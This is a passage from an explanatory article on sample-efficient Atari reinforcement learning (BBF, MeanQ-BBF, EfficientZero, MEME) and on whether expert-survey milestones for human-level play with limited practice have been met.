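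BBF trains in about ten hours on one CPU and half of an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). EfficientZero takes about 8.5 hours but needs four GPUs and around 512 CPU cores. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, BBF reduces GPU time by a factor of at least four. Its training still takes about five times as long as the play it learns from, so on this hardware BBF could not learn in real time.

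### Tests beyond the benchmark

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested BBF with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous move, on the 26 games and on the full set of 55. Its scores did not drop significantly on either set, so memorized sequences of moves cannot account for much of its success.

On the 55 games, BBF scored roughly as well after two hours of play as DQN did after far more. The paper's text puts DQN's play time at 256 hours, about 140 times BBF's, but the caption of a related chart puts it at 500 times, which would be DQN's full 926 hours. The two programs' scores are also roughly equal on the 26 benchmark games and on the other 29, taken separately. DQN dates from 2015, and Schwarzer and colleagues proposed Rainbow's final score as the next target for two hours of play.

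They then continued training to one million steps, or about 18.5 hours of play, at two updates per step. SPR and SR-SPR stopped improving, and SR-SPR's advantage over SPR faded. BBF stayed ahead of both. It passed DQN's final score before 200,000 steps, and by one million it had matched Rainbow's performance at 20 million. So BBF's changes do more than speed up learning in the first two hours, unlike SimPLe's world model, whose advantage over PPO had disappeared by 500,000 steps.

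### Model-free programs in 2026

The most direct successor is MeanQ-BBF. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and averaged their Q-values to choose actions and compute targets. Q-learning always picks the highest estimate, so it tends to pick actions whose values the network has overestimated by chance. Averaging cancels some of that error if the networks make different mistakes, so Feigenbaum and colleagues gave each network its own replay buffer and its own SPR loss. They also removed the target network, arguing that the average is steady enough without it.

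All their tests used two updates per step and five runs per game:

| Program | Weights in the network | IQM | Computing cost relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF, five times wider | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.03 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.11 |

The wider BBF shows that size alone did not produce the gain. However, MeanQ-BBF did better than BBF in only 15 of the 26 games. It scored 20,607 in Up N Down, compared with BBF's 8,038, but in Kangaroo it scored 2,497, below both BBF's 5,344 and the human score.

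MeanQ-BBF also takes a lot of computing to improve on BBF. Raising BBF's updates per step from two to eight takes about four times as much computing, and Schwarzer and colleagues' BBF had an IQM of 1.045 with eight updates. That is higher than MeanQ-BBF's score and took about half the computing, although the figures come from different groups. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect MeanQ-BBF to improve with more updates too, but they lacked the computing resources to test it.

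Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, combined 16 networks at four updates per step. Their program resets a layer when its largest weight exceeds six times the layer's 99th-percentile weight, rather than on a schedule. They report an IQM of 1.070, a median of 1.045 and 14 games above the human score, all slightly higher than BBF's published results. Their reported mean of 1.799 is lower than BBF's.

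Chen and colleagues describe the program as having no self-supervised loss. If the result holds up, such a loss is one way to reach this level but not a requirement. Their smaller tests on four games also suggest limits to the benefits of data reuse and resets. Resets clearly helped only in Alien, and scores in Breakout were highest at a low replay ratio.

Programs designed for a wider range of tasks score much lower. NASDAQ, which also learns to control simulated robots, has an IQM of 0.42 on Atari 100k, and MR.Q, a similar program, has 0.41. Liu and colleagues did not include BBF in their comparison.

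### Should tuning count as practice?

BBF's and SimPLe's designers compared many versions of their programs on the benchmark's own games, and SPR's designers tuned its settings on a subset of them. Running a single version 15 times takes about 28 hours of play per game, so comparing many versions can take hundreds. The final program starts each game without any memory of that play, but the results helped determine its design and settings, so its two hours are hard to compare with a beginner's.

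The comparison is limited because BBF uses the same settings for every game, and an update horizon or a weight decay rate cannot encode where the enemies are in Alien. Tuning can still favour methods that happen to suit these 26 games, but one can test for that on games the designers did not use.

Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF's scores drop less than DQN's on the 29 games outside the benchmark's 26. They also repeated the ablations on those 29 games, at two updates per step. BBF's components generally helped more there than on the 26 games, though they should have helped less if the researchers had fitted them to the 26.

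This is good evidence against narrow overfitting to the benchmark, but the 29 games are also Atari games. BBF takes much of its design from DQN and Rainbow, which researchers had developed on Atari, and Schwarzer and colleagues chose its 15-layer network partly because it had already worked well on Atari with more data. Two hours is therefore a fair measure of how much play the finished program needs to learn another Atari game, but these tests cannot show how well the same settings would work on a different kind of game.

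## Which human-budget Atari milestones have been met

Researchers were forecasting human-level Atari play before Atari 100k existed. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 about when 32 tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Two of the tasks were about Atari, and two others also compared programs with people on the amount of practice they need:

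| Task | Practice allowed | Answers | 50% chance by (pooled) | 50% chance by (median answer) | Median answer in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | No limit | 38 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games | 20 minutes | 33 | 2023 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Match a novice at a randomly chosen computer game | Under 10 minutes | 44 | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 |
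| Beat the best Go players | As many games as they have played | 42 | 2034 | 2024 | 2032 |

Grace and colleagues calculated the pooled dates by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves and finding where the average reached 50%. The median answers are those listed in the writer Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), which compares the survey with a 2022 repeat.

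### Beating the testers with unlimited play

The task with no practice limit was to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". Grace and colleagues gave Frostbite as an example because it requires planning towards sub-goals and had been difficult for DQN. A program can complete the task as worded after any amount of play, including the 41 years that Agent57 needed for its slowest game.

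Grace argued in April 2020 that Agent57 had probably made the task feasible. The human scores for at least 49 of the 57 games came from a professional tester, and Grace assumed that the other eight met a similar standard. Agent57 did not seem to rely on knowledge of particular games. It was harder to show that the task was feasible for all Atari games, since the Atari 2600 has hundreds. But the designers of the standard set had drawn most of its games at random, so a lab that could beat the tester on those games could probably handle the rest with at most another year of work, which would be enough to count as feasible. Eight years of research on the same games might have produced methods that suit only them, but Grace doubted that this would add more than a year.

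Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible. How early that was relative to the survey's forecasts depends on how one reads a small number of answers. Grace and colleagues had asked about each task in two ways, and 19 people answered one Atari version and 20 answered the other. Both groups put the chance at 50% after ten years, in 2026, but one group gave 90% after 15 years and the other only 60% after 20.

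In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) pooled the 2016 answers differently, by taking the median of the numbers that define each person's curve. This moves the 50% date from 2025 to late 2033. Agent57, announced in March 2020, was therefore between five and nearly fourteen years early, depending on the pooling method. Zhang and colleagues also count the task as achieved. Their own survey, conducted mostly in late 2019, had put the 50% date at 2024.

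Others have marked it as not achieved. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a 2023 post from the research group Rethink Priorities, lists it as false as of February 2023. Alexander does too, but rewords the task as beating "the best human Atari players", which is much harder than beating a professional tester. Grace's reading seems better under the original wording, with "all" taken to mean the standard 57 games.

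### Are the tester's scores too low?

Alexander's rewording raises a more general objection, that beating the tester is much easier than beating good players. The tester averaged 30.5 points in Breakout, and EfficientZero averages 414 after two hours of play. Grace noted that higher human scores are easy to find online for some games. In Skiing, by contrast, the tester came fairly close to the best possible result. A program that beats all 57 human scores may therefore be far better than any person at some games and well below the best players at others.

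This is a good reason not to call such a program superhuman. It matters less when people and programs are compared after equal practice, because people who hold records have usually played for much longer than two hours. A fair test against them would give the program as much practice as they had, as the Go task in the survey does. Grace and colleagues estimated that Lee Sedol, one of the best players, had played perhaps 50,000 games in his life, while DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played 100 million against itself, or 2,000 times as many.

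### Half the games after 20 minutes

The other Atari task sets a budget much closer to a human's. The program must outperform "human novices" on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, again without game-specific knowledge. For comparison, Grace and colleagues told respondents that DQN beat professional testers on 47% of games but had trained for hundreds of hours.

Twenty minutes of play is 18,000 environment steps, less than a fifth of the Atari 100k budget. Rainbow with its standard settings would not have started learning by then, because it first collects 20,000 steps. SimPLe still played poorly after 20,000 steps. BBF makes eight updates per step, so it would have made as many as 144,000 updates and gone through three resets. But Atari 100k papers normally report scores after 100,000 steps, and those scores do not show how well a program played after 18,000.

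In an online discussion of EfficientZero, one reader tried to fill this gap by scaling down its final score. EfficientZero's mean score after two hours is about 1.9 times the human score, and 20 minutes is a sixth of that time, so the reader estimated that its score after 20 minutes might be around 0.3 times the human score. The reader thought this was plausible for a novice and concluded that EfficientZero might already have met the milestone.

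The estimate assumes that the learning curve is a straight line, based on a graph said to cover 220,000 frames. But two hours of play is 400,000 frames, or 100,000 steps, so the graph's axis cannot show frames of play over the full budget. If it shows training updates instead, a point one sixth of the way along corresponds to 20 minutes of play only if EfficientZero spreads its updates evenly over its play. Learning curves are also often not straight. SimPLe's, for example, was nearly flat after 50,000 steps.

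A bigger problem is that the estimate uses the mean. To beat novices on half the games, a program needs reasonable scores on many games, and a very high score in Breakout doesn't help with the others. Scaling each game separately gives a less favourable result:

| Game | EfficientZero after two hours | Divided by six |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 14.3 | 2.38 |
| Demon Attack | 7.07 | 1.18 |
| Boxing | 4.38 | 0.73 |
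| Pong (13th best of 26) | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Q\*bert (14th best) | 1.02 | 0.17 |
| Alien | 0.08 | 0.01 |

On these figures, EfficientZero would beat the two-hour tester in only two games, Breakout and Demon Attack. It would score at least 0.19 in 13 games, half of the benchmark, so it would meet the milestone if novices scored below 0.19 in each of those games. However, 0.19 is a much lower threshold than 0.3.

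Whether novices score that low depends on who counts as one, which Grace and colleagues did not specify. A novice could be someone playing for the first time or someone with 20 minutes of practice. Tsividis and colleagues (2017) found that people learning four Atari games neared or passed the "expert" score within 15 minutes. Their plots show best scores, though, while the tester's score is an average over about 20 episodes. A player's best score is often well above their average, so these people may have been further behind the tester than they appear in the plots. Even so, if novices with 15 minutes of practice get anywhere near the expert score, 0.19 is too low a bar for those games.

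Half of the standard 57 Atari games, rounded up, is 29, but Atari 100k contains only 26. A program that beat novices in all 26 would still have to beat them in three others, and the remaining games are harder for programs that learn from little play.

Alexander and the Rethink Priorities post both marked this task as not achieved in 2023. The post counts only results labs have made public, so it could miss something a lab could have done but never tried. A direct test would need a program's scores after 18,000 steps and the scores of real novices on the same games. Without both, the scaled-down estimate is not enough to establish that EfficientZero met the milestone, and EfficientZero's low scores on many games don't rule out that later programs have met it.

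### What the later forecasts add

In 2016, the median estimates for the 20-minute task were a 10% chance within two years, 50% within five and 90% within ten. All of those dates have passed. Respondents in 2022 again put the 50% date five years away, in 2027.

Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but solvable problem, whatever the current year. The 2022 answers support this. Respondents gave 2027 as the 50% date for playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although the program Pluribus had beaten top players in 2019. They also gave 2027 for beating professional testers at all Atari games, although Agent57 had come out two years before the survey.

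Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the questions in 2023 with a much larger group for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and kept tasks on the list even if they thought programs had already achieved them. About 250 people answered each question. Respondents gave each of the two Atari tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, and neither forecast had changed significantly since 2022. The later surveys are weak evidence about whether programs can do these tasks, because respondents may not have known the latest Atari results or may have assumed that a task still on the list must be unsolved.

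### All 57 games with less play

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* presents MEME, Agent57's successor, which also beat the human score in all 57 games. It did so within 390 million frames per game, 200 times fewer than Agent57's 78 billion. This comparison depends on the slowest game, because it uses the point at which each program had passed the human score in all 57. On average across games, MEME reached the human score with 63 times less play than Agent57.

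MEME keeps Agent57's family of policies but learns more from each step. It trains each policy's value estimates on data from all the policies, whereas Agent57 used only data from that policy's own play. It also makes more updates per step and computes its targets with the current network instead of an older copy.

These changes speed up learning but can also make it unstable. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* describes three remedies. MEME rescales the value estimates, because policies that seek novelty and policies that seek points have totals of very different sizes. It also limits how far the estimates can move in an update. Finally, it changes how much of a recording each value target uses. Like EfficientZero, programs of this kind use only part of an old recording and estimate the rest. MEME cuts the recording off less readily, so a reward affects the value estimates for earlier steps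 sooner.

At 60 frames a second, MEME's 390 million frames are about 1,800 hours, or 75 days, of continuous play. This is nearly twice DQN's training and 975 times the Atari 100k budget. MEME meets the all-games standard, but with far more than a human amount of practice.

With two hours per game, the highest counts are much lower. EfficientZero V2 beats the human score in 15 of the 26 Atari 100k games, and Chen and colleagues' 2026 program does so in 14. Taking the best score for each game from BBF, EfficientZero and the later model-based programs would still leave eight games below the human score. BBF narrowly beats the human score in a ninth, Chopper Command, but none of the model-based programs does. The eight include Seaquest and Private Eye, where EfficientZero and BBF barely improve on random play. The full set also has harder games that Atari 100k leaves out, such as Pitfall! and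 Montezuma's Revenge.

### Does prior knowledge make the comparison unfair?

The tester and the program both had two hours of play, but the tester also had a lifetime of experience. A person playing Montezuma's Revenge for the first time can guess what the ladder, key and skull are for, partly because the game's designers drew them for people to recognize. A network that starts with random weights has to learn even that the paddle in Breakout is an object it controls. On this view, a program that matches the tester after two hours has learned much more from those hours than the tester did.

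The opposing view is that people learn fast because they use earlier experience, so a program that starts each game from scratch lacks the ability that the comparison is supposed to measure. Most Atari 100k programs cannot show this ability because each network learns only one game. There was no sign of it even in Mixture-of-World Models, which learns all 26 games together.

Which view is right depends on the goal. Someone who wants a program to learn a new task from a few hours of data can ignore whether a person would have used prior knowledge to do it. But that difference matters a lot when judging whether programs learn as generally as people do, and good scores from separately trained networks provide little evidence on that question.

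The survey tasks also treat prior knowledge differently. In the ten-minute task, where the program has to match a novice at a randomly chosen game, Grace and colleagues explicitly allow training on other games. The two Atari tasks exclude only "game-specific" knowledge, so a program that had practised on other Atari games could arguably still qualify. General-purpose models are harder to judge, because a model trained on large amounts of internet text has probably read descriptions of Frostbite and advice on how to play it. If it then played well within 20 minutes, it would be unclear how much of its skill came from those 20 minutes and how much from what it had read.

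### Does practice in a model count?

A related dispute is whether to count the play that a program simulates internally. In the online discussion of EfficientZero, one critic imagined someone who learns the rules of chess in 15 minutes and then spends 8,000 years playing against themselves mentally. This person would have become good at chess after only 15 minutes of real play, but comparing them with an ordinary beginner would be misleading.

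EfficientZero's own figures are less extreme. It searches 50 predicted positions before each action, or 5 million over 100,000 steps. At 15 steps per second, that is about 93 hours of predicted play for less than two hours of real play, and its searches on old recordings add more. EfficientZero also keeps returning to the real game, so unlike the chess player in the example, it can correct its predictions.

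The critic accepted that EfficientZero could still be an important advance, since simulated practice is much cheaper than real practice in fields such as robotics. One reply was that only the result matters, and that if machines can learn efficiently from imagined games and people cannot, that is an advantage of machines. Another was that people may also rehearse without noticing. Tetris players sometimes dream about falling blocks, and nobody knows how much the brain practices this way. The critic still thought that the hidden practice mattered for anyone comparing EfficientZero with the brain. Atari 100k cannot settle that question, because it counts only steps in the real game.
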